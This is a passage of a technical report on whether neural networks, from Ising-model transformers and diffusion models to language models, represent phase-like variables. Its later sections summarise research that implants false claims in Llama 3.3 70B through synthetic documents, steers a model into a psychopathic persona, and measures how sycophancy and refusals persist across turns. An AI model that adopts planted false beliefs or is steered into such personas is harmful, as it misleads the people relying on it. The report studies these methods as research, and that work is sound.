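Özönder trained transformers to predict hidden spins from visible ones, a task that needs no labels. A transformer is a network whose attention mechanism lets each position use information from every other position. He simulated 100 grids of 80 by 80 spins at each of 29 temperatures between 1.6 and 20, and trained a single-layer transformer with four attention heads from scratch at each temperature. He hid 6% of the spins in every training pass.

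After five passes, the error was low at temperatures up to 2.2 and uniformly high from 2.3 upwards. The attention patterns also changed abruptly between 2.1 and 2.2. Özönder concludes that ordered configurations are easier to learn, and that this difference reveals the critical temperature.

The shape of the error curve also suggests what these networks learned. A hidden spin has all four neighbours visible 78% of the time, and once these are known, no other spin helps to predict it. An ideal predictor would therefore rely mostly on neighbours. Its average uncertainty about a spin with four visible neighbours would be about 0.37 bits at the critical temperature and would change gradually as the temperature rises. A predictor that used only the majority direction would do worse, with an uncertainty on an infinite grid of 0.49 bits at $T=2.2$ and one bit at every temperature above 2.27. Özönder's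 curve looks much more like that of the majority-direction predictor. After so little training, the networks had probably learned something about the majority direction and little about neighbours.

If so, this modestly supports Claim C, but there is a simpler explanation. If the training grids at a given temperature all happened to point the same way, a network could lower its error by always guessing that direction. To rule this out, we would need to compare its predictions on up grids and down grids, but Özönder compares temperatures instead.

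Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, studied autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct the input from them. They trained the networks on 300,000 unlabelled grids of 16 by 16 spins at five temperatures from 2.1 to 2.4. They ran the simulations from 30 different random starts to include both up and down states without a bias towards either. The autoencoders learned the magnetisation first and the energy later, though some deep ones stalled before learning either.

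The order makes sense for this task. Suppose we write up as 1 and down as 0, and measure the error by the mean squared difference per spin. A uniform grey image, with every value at 0.5, has an error of 0.25. If we know the magnetisation, we can choose the right shade of grey, which reduces the error to $(1-m^2)/4$, or 0.096 for $m=0.785$, the spontaneous magnetisation at $T=2.2$. This single number removes more than half the error, but only if it has the right sign. The energy doesn't determine the sign, because it is the same for an image and its negative.

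This is the best evidence so far that a network can find the variable that carries a magnet's phase label without being given it. But the evidence comes from small grids near the critical temperature, where the magnetisation takes many intermediate values. There the autoencoder learns a graded brightness, which is less than a clear representation of the magnet as being in one of two phases.

### An experiment that would test for the phase label

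A decisive test would use one temperature well below the critical temperature of 2.27, such as $T=2$, and equal numbers of grids from the up and down phases. Energy has the same distribution in both phases, so the network could not use it to tell them apart. The network would take one patch as input and predict spins about 100 sites away, far enough that little besides the phase would help the prediction.

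We could then train a probe on the network's activations to estimate the probability $q$ it assigns to the grid being in the up phase. If an intervention changed $q$ from nearly 1 to nearly 0, an ideal predictor's probability of an up spin should fall from 0.96 to 0.04 for every distant spin at once. Predictions for spins next to the visible patch should change less, because they also depend on their neighbours. If the network predicted well but no such intervention worked, that would be evidence against C. The network might be storing many separate local cues instead of a single phase probability.

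*IsingFormer* (2025) describes a small transformer that could be a starting point for testing whether a network learns the phase label. The model has two layers and two attention heads, and it generates Ising configurations one spin at a time. It receives the temperature as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the regime. But it generates the spins in a zigzag order across the grid, so its input nearly always includes a neighbour of the spin it has to predict. Testing for the phase label would require a wide gap between the visible spins and the predicted ones.

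### Labels that networks fail to learn

Some global labels are very hard to learn because no small patch reveals them. Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, trained several kinds of network to reproduce data from the toric code, a quantum error-correcting code on a square lattice. The networks received only samples showing which of the code's checks were violated. Each error changes two checks, so the number of violated checks is always even.

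At error rates below about 0.109, deeper convolutional networks learned that the number of violated checks on a lattice of 49 checks must be even. Above that rate, only about half of their samples had an even number of violated checks. Their distributions differed from the true one by at least one bit, which is the amount of information in whether the number is even or odd. Transformers and recurrent networks gave similar results.

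Kumar and colleagues explain the failure with a toy model. Suppose a network's distribution is correct except that it flips each of $n$ bits with probability $r$. The training signal that would reduce $r$ is proportional to about $(1-2r)^n$. For 49 bits and $r=0.25$, this factor is about $2\times10^{-15}$, far too small to guide training. They also prove that learning algorithms that measure only a few variables at a time can't efficiently learn a label that leaves the statistics of every small group of variables unchanged. A network can represent the rule, however, and one that started near the right answer learned successfully.

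The majority direction of a magnet doesn't have this problem, since even a single spin is evidence for it. Redundancy, the condition that a natural latent can be read from separate parts, therefore also helps predict which labels ordinary training will find. Claim C is much more plausible for labels readable from a patch than for labels like Wegner's stored bit.

The reverse error is also possible, because a model can have several stable states that do not come from phases in the data. In *Knowledge as a Breaking of Ergodicity*, He and Lubchenko (2024) study generative models made of binary spins. A complete model of $N$ spins needs $2^N$ coupling constants, which is impractical even for modest $N$. They argue that leaving out some of these constants can split the model into several free-energy minima, like coexisting phases, and suggest using a separate model for each minimum. A researcher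 who finds distinct stable states inside a network should therefore check that they correspond to something in the data.

### How a diffusion model commits to a class

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, offer a test on more realistic data. During training, added noise gradually turns each image into static, and a network learns to reverse this. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Whether the image will show a cat or a dog, for example, is undecided at the start and settled by the end.

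Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, compare this choice to a magnet settling into a direction. In their simplest example the data consist of two numbers, $-1$ and $+1$. The noisy value is $\theta$ times the original plus random noise of variance $1-\theta^2$, and $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. At first, the ideal denoising force pulls every value towards zero. Zero becomes unstable when $\theta$ passes

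$$\theta_c=\sqrt{\sqrt2-1}\approx0.644,$$

and two new stable points appear, which move towards $-1$ and $+1$. The equation for them closely resembles the one for a simplified magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other. Random fluctuations long before this point die away, and later ones rarely change the outcome, so the choice depends mainly on fluctuations around $\theta_c$.

This predicts that a model can skip the early part of generation without much harm. Raya and Ambrogioni tested the prediction on image sets that included handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects. Image quality stayed about the same as they started generation later, then worsened sharply past a certain point. Choosing the statistics of the late start carefully also improved fast generation. With five denoising steps on the image set CIFAR-10, it cut a standard measure of error from 84.8 to 42.5.

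A diffusion model that generates a single number can't show a sharp transition, because the choice between two values is gradual. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) show how the transition sharpens when there are many pixels. They consider two classes whose average images differ a little in each of $d$ pixel values. To find when a sample's class is settled, they stop generation partway, make two copies of the sample and let each continue with its own random noise. If the copies always end in the same class, the class was already settled when they were made.

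Let $t$ be the noising time, so that a fraction $e^{-t}$ of the original signal remains. The copies begin to agree around

$$t_S=\tfrac12\log d.$$

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d=3{,}072$ and $t_S\approx4$. At $t_S$, each pixel value retains only about 1.8% of its signal, yet in the simplest case the copies agree 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each pixel alone gives almost no evidence of the class, but thousands of them together give enough. The transition lasts about equally long for any $d$, so it becomes sharper relative to $t_S$ as $d$ grows. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages when the data consist of up and down spins instead of continuous values.

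Real images fall into classes within classes. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) describes experiments in which trained models go through a series of transitions that correspond to this hierarchy.

Biroli and colleagues also find a later stage, in a model that fits its training set perfectly, when the sample commits to one training image and reproduces it. They liken this to the formation of a glass. A class resembles a phase label because many possible images share each value, but the identity of a training image is more like a record. Commitment alone therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on something phase-like.

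The commitment to a class also lies in the partly denoised image, not in a lasting state of the network. At each step, an ordinary diffusion model receives only the current image, the noise level and perhaps a prompt, so it has to infer the class again. The experiments on commitment measure how stable that inference is, but they don't identify which internal activations represent it.

### When local denoising is enough

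A noisy magnet shows why a denoiser sometimes needs the whole image. Suppose we take a very cold magnet, a grid in which almost all spins agree, flip each spin with some probability and try to restore the original. When 5% of spins are flipped, a few neighbours are usually enough to correct each error, but with more noise we need a larger window to identify the majority direction reliably. The table gives, for each noise level, the approximate side length of a square window whose majority vote is wrong once in 100,000 tries.

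| Share of spins flipped | Side of window needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10 |
| 40% | 21 |
| 45% | 42 |
| 49% | 213 |

On a grid of side 100, local windows work up to 45% noise. At 49%, a majority vote over the whole grid gives the right direction about 98% of the time, and no small window can replace it. At 49.9%, even the whole grid gives the wrong direction 42% of the time, so there is little global information left to use. Global denoising matters most in the narrow range between 45% and 49.9%. In that range, if each region chose its direction from a small window, the result would be a patchwork of up and down areas.

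Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, make this precise for images. Let $A$ be a small patch, $B$ a ring around it and $C$ everything else. The conditional mutual information $I(A;C\mid B)$ measures how much we can still learn about $A$ from $C$ once we know $B$. If it decays exponentially as the ring widens, its decay length is called the Markov length. They prove that if the Markov length stays finite along the whole noising path, local denoisers can recover the data. The ring's width must be proportional to the Markov length times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the size of the image.

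In handwritten digits, the conditional information is small in a clean image, because the surrounding pixels nearly determine the one in the centre, and in pure noise, because all pixels are independent. It peaks at noise levels of about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, where distant pixels become important for predicting the central one. The correlation between any two pixels does not reveal this peak, because it only decreases as noise is added.

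Hu and colleagues then generated digits with different combinations of local and global denoisers. Local denoisers with a window of 7 by 7 pixels gave unrecognisable images when used at every noise level. Using a global denoiser only between noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5, and local ones elsewhere, worked as well as using the global denoiser throughout. With local denoisers in that range and the global one elsewhere, many digits were hard to recognise.

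They describe the noisy and clean ends as different phases of the data distribution. By their definition, two distributions belong to the same phase if local noising can turn one into the other and local denoising can reverse the change along the same path. We call these phases regimes, while the digit that appears is closer to a phase label.

*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises firmer results for spin systems. If the system is hot enough, the Markov length stays finite at every noise level, so local denoising always works. If distant spins are correlated, as in an equal mixture of the up and down phases, the Markov length must diverge at some noise level. Even then, local denoising works as long as the noise is weak. Nobody has yet extended these proofs to data with continuous values, such as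 images.

### Why commitment and global information coincide

Zhang and colleagues looked for both effects in two large image generators. DiT-XL generates images from a class name, and Stable Diffusion 3 from a text description. At each noise level, they measured how much the network's output changed when they removed the class name or description, and how much it changed when they let each part of the image draw only on nearby parts. The two changes peaked together, near a noise level of 0.2 in DiT-XL and close to pure noise in Stable Diffusion 3.

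They also tested the effect on finished images. When DiT-XL received the class "golden retriever" only at noise levels between 0.2 and 0.7, it still produced a recognisable dog. Supplying the class only outside this range gave much worse results. Restricting the network to local information throughout produced small patches of dog merged together, much like the patchwork in the magnet.

The agreement is imperfect. When the researchers added noise to a finished image and let DiT-XL restore it without a class name, the class usually survived up to a noise level of about 0.5, not 0.2. Zhang and colleagues think the network uses global information at low noise levels even though it doesn't need to. Their local version is also only approximately local, because information can still travel across the image through successive layers.

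Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, prove that the two effects must overlap under one assumption. Let $S$ be the class. They assume that knowing it removes at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the information that distant regions share:

$$I(A;C\mid B,S)\le(1-\alpha)\,I(A;C\mid B).$$

This is a weaker version of the mediation condition for a natural latent, and when $\alpha=1$ the class explains all the remaining dependence. When there is little noise, the ring $B$ already reveals the class, so the distant region can add almost nothing. When there is too much noise, even the whole image reveals nothing about the class. Under the assumption, distant information can therefore be important only at intermediate noise levels, when the sample commits to a class. The theorem doesn't imply that global information is needed throughout the commitment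 window, which can be wider than the range where that information matters.

The assumption fails for labels that depend jointly on distant parts, such as whether the total number of objects is even. Knowing such a label can make the parts more dependent on each other. Kumar and colleagues' networks failed to learn this same kind of label.

For real images, the assumption seems to hold only partly. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 descriptions of 64 scenes at three levels of detail and measured how much the descriptions reduced the difference between local and global predictions. Five-word descriptions reduced it by 20.7%, and descriptions of 35 to 39 words by 24.4%. A complete mediator would remove the difference, and the phase label nearly does so for distant patches of a cold magnet. Some of the remaining difference may come from the crude method used to make the network local.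 The rest would be shared information that the descriptions leave out, perhaps about lighting, pose or layout. A good predictor of images has to represent that information too.

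## Whether a language model's stable beliefs behave like phase labels

Suppose a language model is given a long letter in French and continues it for many pages. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. It is a fact about the world that the letter is in French. The model's belief about that fact is the nearly total probability it gives to French continuations. After several pages, the computation is in a self-sustaining state, because the model's own French is enough to keep it writing French even if the original letter has dropped out of its context window, the stretch of recent text it can use.

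A lasting fact about the world, a stable belief in a model, and a self-sustaining state within the model can occur separately. When a country moves its capital, a model trained earlier keeps its old belief. A belief can also be stable only because the evidence for it stays in the text. Apart from its trained weights, a transformer has only the text so far and the results it has computed from that text, so it can infer the text's language again at every token. Only the self-sustaining state resembles a cold magnet, in which the spins keep one another aligned.

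Claim C is that a good predictor's robust high-level beliefs are about phase-like variables. Reports that a model "locks in" or falls into an "attractor" are usually about self-sustaining states rather than beliefs, and they need different evidence.

### Text as a mixture of sources

Every long stretch of a document reveals its language, and often its author or topic. A predictor can therefore treat a document as coming from one of many sources and infer which one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In their theory, each document has a hidden concept that sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each move.

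An ideal predictor averages its predictions over all concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the text so far. Xie and colleagues prove that as a prompt includes more examples of a task, the concept behind them comes to outweigh every other, provided each example favours it by enough to exceed a penalty. The penalty arises because prompts join unrelated examples, which ordinary documents rarely do. Small transformers and recurrent networks trained on artificial data of this kind learned from examples in context, and this ability depended on the data having such concepts.

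Small differences between sources add up quickly. Suppose there are two equally likely sources, and each token favours the true one by 0.01 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The average gain per token is equivalent to raising the odds by only about 1%, but after 1,000 tokens the log odds average 10 nats, or

$$e^{10}\approx 22{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The evidence also fluctuates. If the sources differ slightly at every token, the variance of the log odds is about twice their mean, so the standard deviation after 1,000 tokens is 4.5 nats. The odds at that point usually lie between about 250 and 2 million to 1, but they favour the wrong source about 1.3% of the time. After 10,000 tokens, they favour the wrong source less than once in a trillion times.

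Separate long stretches of text each support a belief about the source, so the evidence for it is redundant. The belief can also resist local contradiction. Suppose an English document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a French quotation at any point. A paragraph of French at that point then lowers the log odds that the document is English by at most about 9.2 nats, the logarithm of 10,000, because once a quotation has begun, its wording is about as likely in an English document as in a French one. Several pages of English easily outweigh that. Ordinary Bayesian updating can produce this resistance without interactions between tokens.

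However, something outside the text determines its source, just as something outside the rolls determines a die's bias. For example, a French author was already French before writing the first word. Different sources also follow different rules, whereas phases are different global states under the same rules. So a predictor can have a very stable belief about a natural latent of its text even though that latent is not a phase label.

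### Belief-state geometry

Researchers can check whether a network computes such beliefs if they know exactly how the data arose. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. Let $\eta$ be the list of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities for emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. Seeing $x$ changes the observer's belief to

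$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf 1$ adds up the entries, so the new probabilities sum to one.

One process that Shai and colleagues studied has three hidden states, so an observer's belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's residual stream, the main channel between its layers, and fitted a linear map from these numbers to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even on inputs they had not used for fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

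The second process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by a third that indicates whether they differ. Several distinct beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The transformer still kept these beliefs distinct, since the distances between its internal states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

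These results show that networks can represent beliefs, but not that they represent beliefs about lasting facts more faithfully than others. In the three-state process, the hidden state keeps changing, and the network represents beliefs about it just as faithfully.

The repeating process does contain a lasting fact, which is the position of the check bits. If every third bit checks the two before it, that position never changes, and the same rules allow three positions. In the terms used for automata, these are three space-time phases. No pair of bits reveals the position, but a long stretch does. A wrong position passes each check by chance half the time, so it passes ten checks about once in a thousand.

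But this label lasts only because the process never makes an error. Once an observer is certain of the position, a wrong check bit has probability zero, so the update formula would divide by zero if one appeared. The experiment therefore can't test whether the network's belief would survive a local contradiction. It also doesn't test for hysteresis, where a system's state depends on how it reached its present conditions. The fit is to the Bayesian formula itself, so ordinary updating explains the result completely.

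*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* describes the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it doesn't depend on attention. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the work to full-sized language models given the output of a hidden Markov model in their prompt. A linear map recovers the belief state from their activations, and changing the activations changes the predictions. That change might still come only from the part of the belief that determines the next token. For natural text, where nobody knows the true hidden states, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a few promising candidates and treats them as preliminary.

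### Sharp changes under evidence and steering

A belief about a source can seem to switch suddenly as evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied such switches in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers by a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how often it answered a new question in character. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for answers in and out of character.

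They fitted the log odds of an answer in character with

$$\log\text{odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of steering. The constant $b$ is the model's initial leaning, usually strongly against the persona, while $a$ and $\gamma$ measure the effects of steering and examples. The exponent $\alpha$ allows each further example to count for less than the one before. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour over five personas. It also predicted how many examples would tip the model into the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

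Bigelow and colleagues call the two sides of this tipping point phases. In this report's terms they are regimes, because they occur at different values of $N$ and $m$. For any one pair of values, the formula gives a single belief.

The switch can also look abrupt without any interaction to sharpen it. Going from 10% to 90% probability always takes 4.4 nats of evidence. If each example adds one nat and the model starts at log-odds of $-5$ nats, the change happens between about 3 and 7 examples. If it starts at $-50$, the change happens between about 48 and 52. The second switch is much sharper relative to the total number of examples, just as a diffusion model's choice of class is sharper for images with many pixels.

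Hysteresis would be better evidence of a phase. If we slowly reverse the field on a cold magnet, its magnetization keeps its old direction for a while after the field changes sign. Bigelow and colleagues' formula allows no hysteresis, because turning the steering up and back down returns the same belief. But they didn't test this, so the formula's excellent fit doesn't rule out hysteresis.

Some evidence suggests that the formula leaves out part of the model's state. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) induces beliefs in several ways, including a summary of past observations, a stated rate and a steering vector, then adds the same new observations to each. For an ideal observer, a belief's resistance to change depends on how much evidence supports it. In language models, beliefs that give the same predictions and rest on equal evidence can still respond differently to the same observations.

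The order of evidence can also affect a model's beliefs. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that places the same finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral material. A model that ignored order would report the same belief each time. Position had the largest effect in a classifier that doesn't state a probability in words. This dependence on order departs from ideal updating, but it isn't enough to show hysteresis, because a model could give more weight to some positions than to others.

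### Implanted facts

Training can also install a belief in a model's weights, where it persists from one conversation to the next. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news events and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, worked better than editing the weights directly or using a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

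The implanted beliefs had wide effects. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The belief also affected its answers to questions that never mentioned baking temperatures, such as questions about a bakery's maintenance budget. This is a kind of redundancy, because many separate tasks reveal the same belief.

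Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the beliefs persisted when challenged. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model mostly kept beliefs from synthetic documents in both tests, but often abandoned beliefs from a prompt. In a separate model, Qwen3-32B, reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made little difference.

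Bayesian updating offers a simple explanation for this. Tens of thousands of documents provide far more evidence than one debate, and a claim that contradicts much of what the model already knows starts with a lower probability, which is consistent with the most absurd claims being the most fragile. But this explanation doesn't fit the model with the false law of gravity, which used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A model that represented the claim as a single variable with one probability would judge it the same way in both tasks. For this claim, the model behaved more as if it had several local cues that different questions activated.

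The results from probes were also mixed. Probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that distinguished the false ones. This worked for most false claims, but not for the most plausible ones. A difference in representation doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, since it may come from the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

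An implanted fact persists more like data on a disk than like a magnet's direction. The training documents determine what the weights store, and the weights stay fixed while the model runs, so no ongoing process has to restore them. Whether the belief holds up in conversation still depends on how the model uses the weights.

When a model reached a verdict early in its written reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely reversed it later. This suggests a self-sustaining state, since the verdict had become part of the model's input. But an ideal predictor of text would also treat an early verdict as evidence about what comes next, because most writers stay consistent. To test whether the verdict itself sustains the belief, researchers would have to give a model the same facts with opposite first verdicts.

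### When a model writes its own context

When a model generates text, its earlier choices determine its later input. This makes a genuine phase label possible, because text generated by one fixed rule for choosing tokens might settle into any of several long-run patterns.

Strictly, the stable beliefs of a language model with a finite context window do not behave like phase labels. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats the whole window as the state of a Markov chain. If every token always has some positive probability, any full window can turn into any other, so the chain has one stationary distribution and the prompt eventually stops affecting its distribution. *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (2025) describes such a generator in physical terms as a one-dimensional system with finite-range interactions,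 which, like an Ising chain, cannot keep a permanent pattern.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Let $K$ be the window length and $\varepsilon$ the smallest probability of turning one full window into another in $K$ steps. Zekri and colleagues prove that after $n$ tokens, the remaining influence of the prompt on the probability of any window is at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}.$$

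If the rarest token has probability one in a million and $K$ is 1,000, $\varepsilon$ could be as small as $10^{-6000}$, and the bound then guarantees nothing within any realistic time. Temperature, a setting that makes a language model's token choices more random when raised, also matters. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the starting text stopped affecting the output after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it still had an effect after a million steps.

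The two-source example shows what a good predictor would do during this time. Suppose first that it has unlimited memory, starts with a probability of 0.7 for source A, and samples each token from its own predictions. Averaged over the possible next tokens, its probability for A stays the same, so this belief is a martingale. But within each run, the tokens increasingly favour one source, and the belief drifts towards certainty. The model ends up writing as A for ever in 70% of runs and as B in the rest.

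Every run uses the same rule for choosing tokens, and chance early in the text decides between two permanent outcomes. For this predictor, the source is now much like a phase label. Outside circumstances fixed the source in the training text, but in the generated text the model's own tokens select and maintain it. The rule isn't local, though, because it gives old evidence as much weight as recent evidence.

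With a finite window, the model can switch only if the window happens to fill with text that favours the other source. The table gives rough estimates, again for sources that differ by 0.01 nats per token.

| Context window | Average evidence in the window | Chance that text from one source favours the other | Rough time before a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | 1.3% | Tens of thousands of tokens |
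| 10,000 tokens | 100 nats | $8\times10^{-13}$ | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ tokens |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,000 nats | About $10^{-110}$ | More than $10^{100}$ tokens |

The lifetime grows exponentially with the window, as the lifetime of a magnet's label does with the magnet's side length. This calculation assumes the source never changes. If the training text changes source every 5,000 tokens on average, an ideal predictor gives each token a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a new source. When it generates text, it switches sources at that rate, even with a longer window. How long the label lasts therefore depends on what the model has learned about how often real documents change source.

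Actual models may also drift in ways that an ideal predictor would not. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites findings that language models violate the martingale property. If so, reading its own output could push a model's belief in one direction on average, even though that output contains no new evidence about the world.

### What long-range attention changes

The theorem about finite windows does not cover a generator with unlimited history. Whether such a generator can have more than one long-run distribution depends on how quickly the influence of the distant past fades. *Unique Bernoulli g-measures* (2010) reviews the theory. Let $v_n$ be the most that symbols more than $n$ steps back can change the log probability of the next symbol. If the sum of $v_n^2$ is finite and every symbol always has positive probability, the long-run distribution is unique. The sum is finite if $v_n$ falls as $1/n$,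 but not if it falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Maury Bramson and Steven Kalikow showed that some generators with slowly fading influence have more than one long-run distribution.

Attention need not fade with distance at all. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, analyse a transformer with just two tokens, whose single layer attends equally to its whole history. Let $x$ be the share of the first token minus the share of the second, $\tau$ the temperature and $a$ a fixed weight. As the text grows, $x$ follows

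$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a}{\tau}x\Big)-x,$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of the number of tokens. Setting the right side to zero gives the equation for a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other.

Above $\tau=a$, the only stable outcome is an equal mix of the two tokens. Below $\tau=a$, two outcomes are stable, and the prompt and early chance determine which one occurs. At $\tau=a/2$, about 98% of the tokens are eventually of one kind. A transformer has a real phase label here, since both outcomes are stable under the same rule and at the same temperature. The text records the label redundantly, because any long stretch reveals it and a few contrary tokens barely change the average.

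Forgetting can be slow even above the threshold, because each new token barely changes the average of a long history. At $\tau=1.25a$, a small initial imbalance shrinks on average as the number of tokens to the power $-0.2$, so the text has to become 100,000 times longer for the imbalance to fall to a tenth of its original size.

Blumer and colleagues also cover transformers with many layers and the usual components. Each such model has a temperature above which the statistics of its history settle to the same limit for every prompt. No single temperature is high enough for all models, because larger output weights can cancel the effect of a higher temperature. Below its threshold, a model may not settle. In a three-token example, each token makes one of the others less likely, in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and the shares of the three tokens never converge.

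These results require unlimited history, because with a finite window the two-token model can switch between its outcomes after a long enough run of unlikely tokens. The results also concern statistics such as token frequencies, so a model may have several stable patterns that don't correspond to any meaningful belief. For example, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes repetitive loops as attracting points or cycles of the generation process. A model stuck repeating one phrase is in a very stable state that carries little information about the world.

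### What long conversations show

Evidence from ordinary language models is much less clear. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested whether refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the truth) persist from one answer to the next in three open models. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it recurs after an answer that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer that doesn't. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference.

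The sum averaged 1.31 overall and nearly 1.6 for refusals. In a two-state Markov chain, an answer's influence is multiplied at each turn by the sum's excess over 1. Even at the highest value, 0.59, only about 7% of the influence would remain after five turns. The chain therefore has a short memory, but Simhi and colleagues also found small effects from earlier answers that this simple model leaves out.

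Part of the persistence may come from the order of the questions. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to get similar answers even without memory. When they shuffled the topics, the carryover largely disappeared. When they gave one model the same question after different earlier answers, the sums on the two refusal sets were only 1.17 and 1.05. That comparison used only questions whose answers varied, so it isn't an exact correction, but it suggests that the larger figures overstate the effect of memory.

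Conversations between models seem to show stronger attractors. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each response into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning and style. Conversations began close together and moved apart, and each model's conversations ended in their own region. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and so did conversations where the copies had no side to defend.

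If each model has one region, that region is the opposite of a phase label, because the endpoint shows which model is talking, and hence which rules apply, but not how the conversation began. A magnet with a single phase behaves the same way. The analysis also can't show that the conversations lost information about their topics, because Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average before comparing responses. The same caution applies to the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards the same nearly wordless ending.

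To find phases in conversation, researchers would need to show that one model, at fixed settings, reaches different endpoints depending on how the conversation starts. Ko and Geiping cite a 2026 study by Bricknell that comes closer to this. It found distinct clusters of endpoints in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the opening conversation. But the model can keep reading the opening as long as it remains in the context window, so the endpoint may be just another inference from that text.

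## What the identification would change in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network represents and how it computes its output. This is hard partly because a language model produces thousands of numbers for every token at every layer, and nobody knows in advance which combinations matter. If Claim C is right that a good predictor's robust high-level beliefs are about phase-like variables, researchers would have a better idea of what to look for, namely variables that have few values, appear in many places at once and survive small disturbances.

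The argument that this would make networks easier to read has four premises:

1. A good predictor must track whatever links distant observations.
2. In a system with several phases, that link is the phase label.
3. Training gives different networks similar representations of the label.
4. An interpreter can therefore find the label with a few probes and translate it reliably.

Wentworth argues more broadly in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that interpretability is stuck because nobody understands natural abstractions, the concepts that suit a physical system whatever kind of mind studies it. He hopes to use that understanding to find an AI's internal concepts, choose a good goal among them and direct the AI's own search towards it.

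### From distant observations to a label

To predict distant observations, a network needs information about what links them, but it doesn't need a separate variable for the link. For example, a transformer can infer an article's topic from the original words each time the topic matters.

A defender can reply that the model has to predict the next token from the activations at the last position, which are a few thousand numbers however long the text is. A compact summary is an efficient way to fit a long text into that space. This is reasonable, but nearby words are often enough to predict the next token, so training may only weakly favor keeping a summary. Even so, the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens.

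A more basic problem is that the link between distant observations need not be a phase label. The lasting facts about Wentworth's box of gas provide such a link but are not phase labels, and the same is true of a document's author or language.

The defender could rely on natural latents instead of phases. The rest of the argument would still work, but it would lose its most distinctive predictions. A continuous quantity such as temperature has no separate states to settle into, so there is no reason to expect a network to correct small changes in it or to switch suddenly between two values.

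### The dispute over convergence

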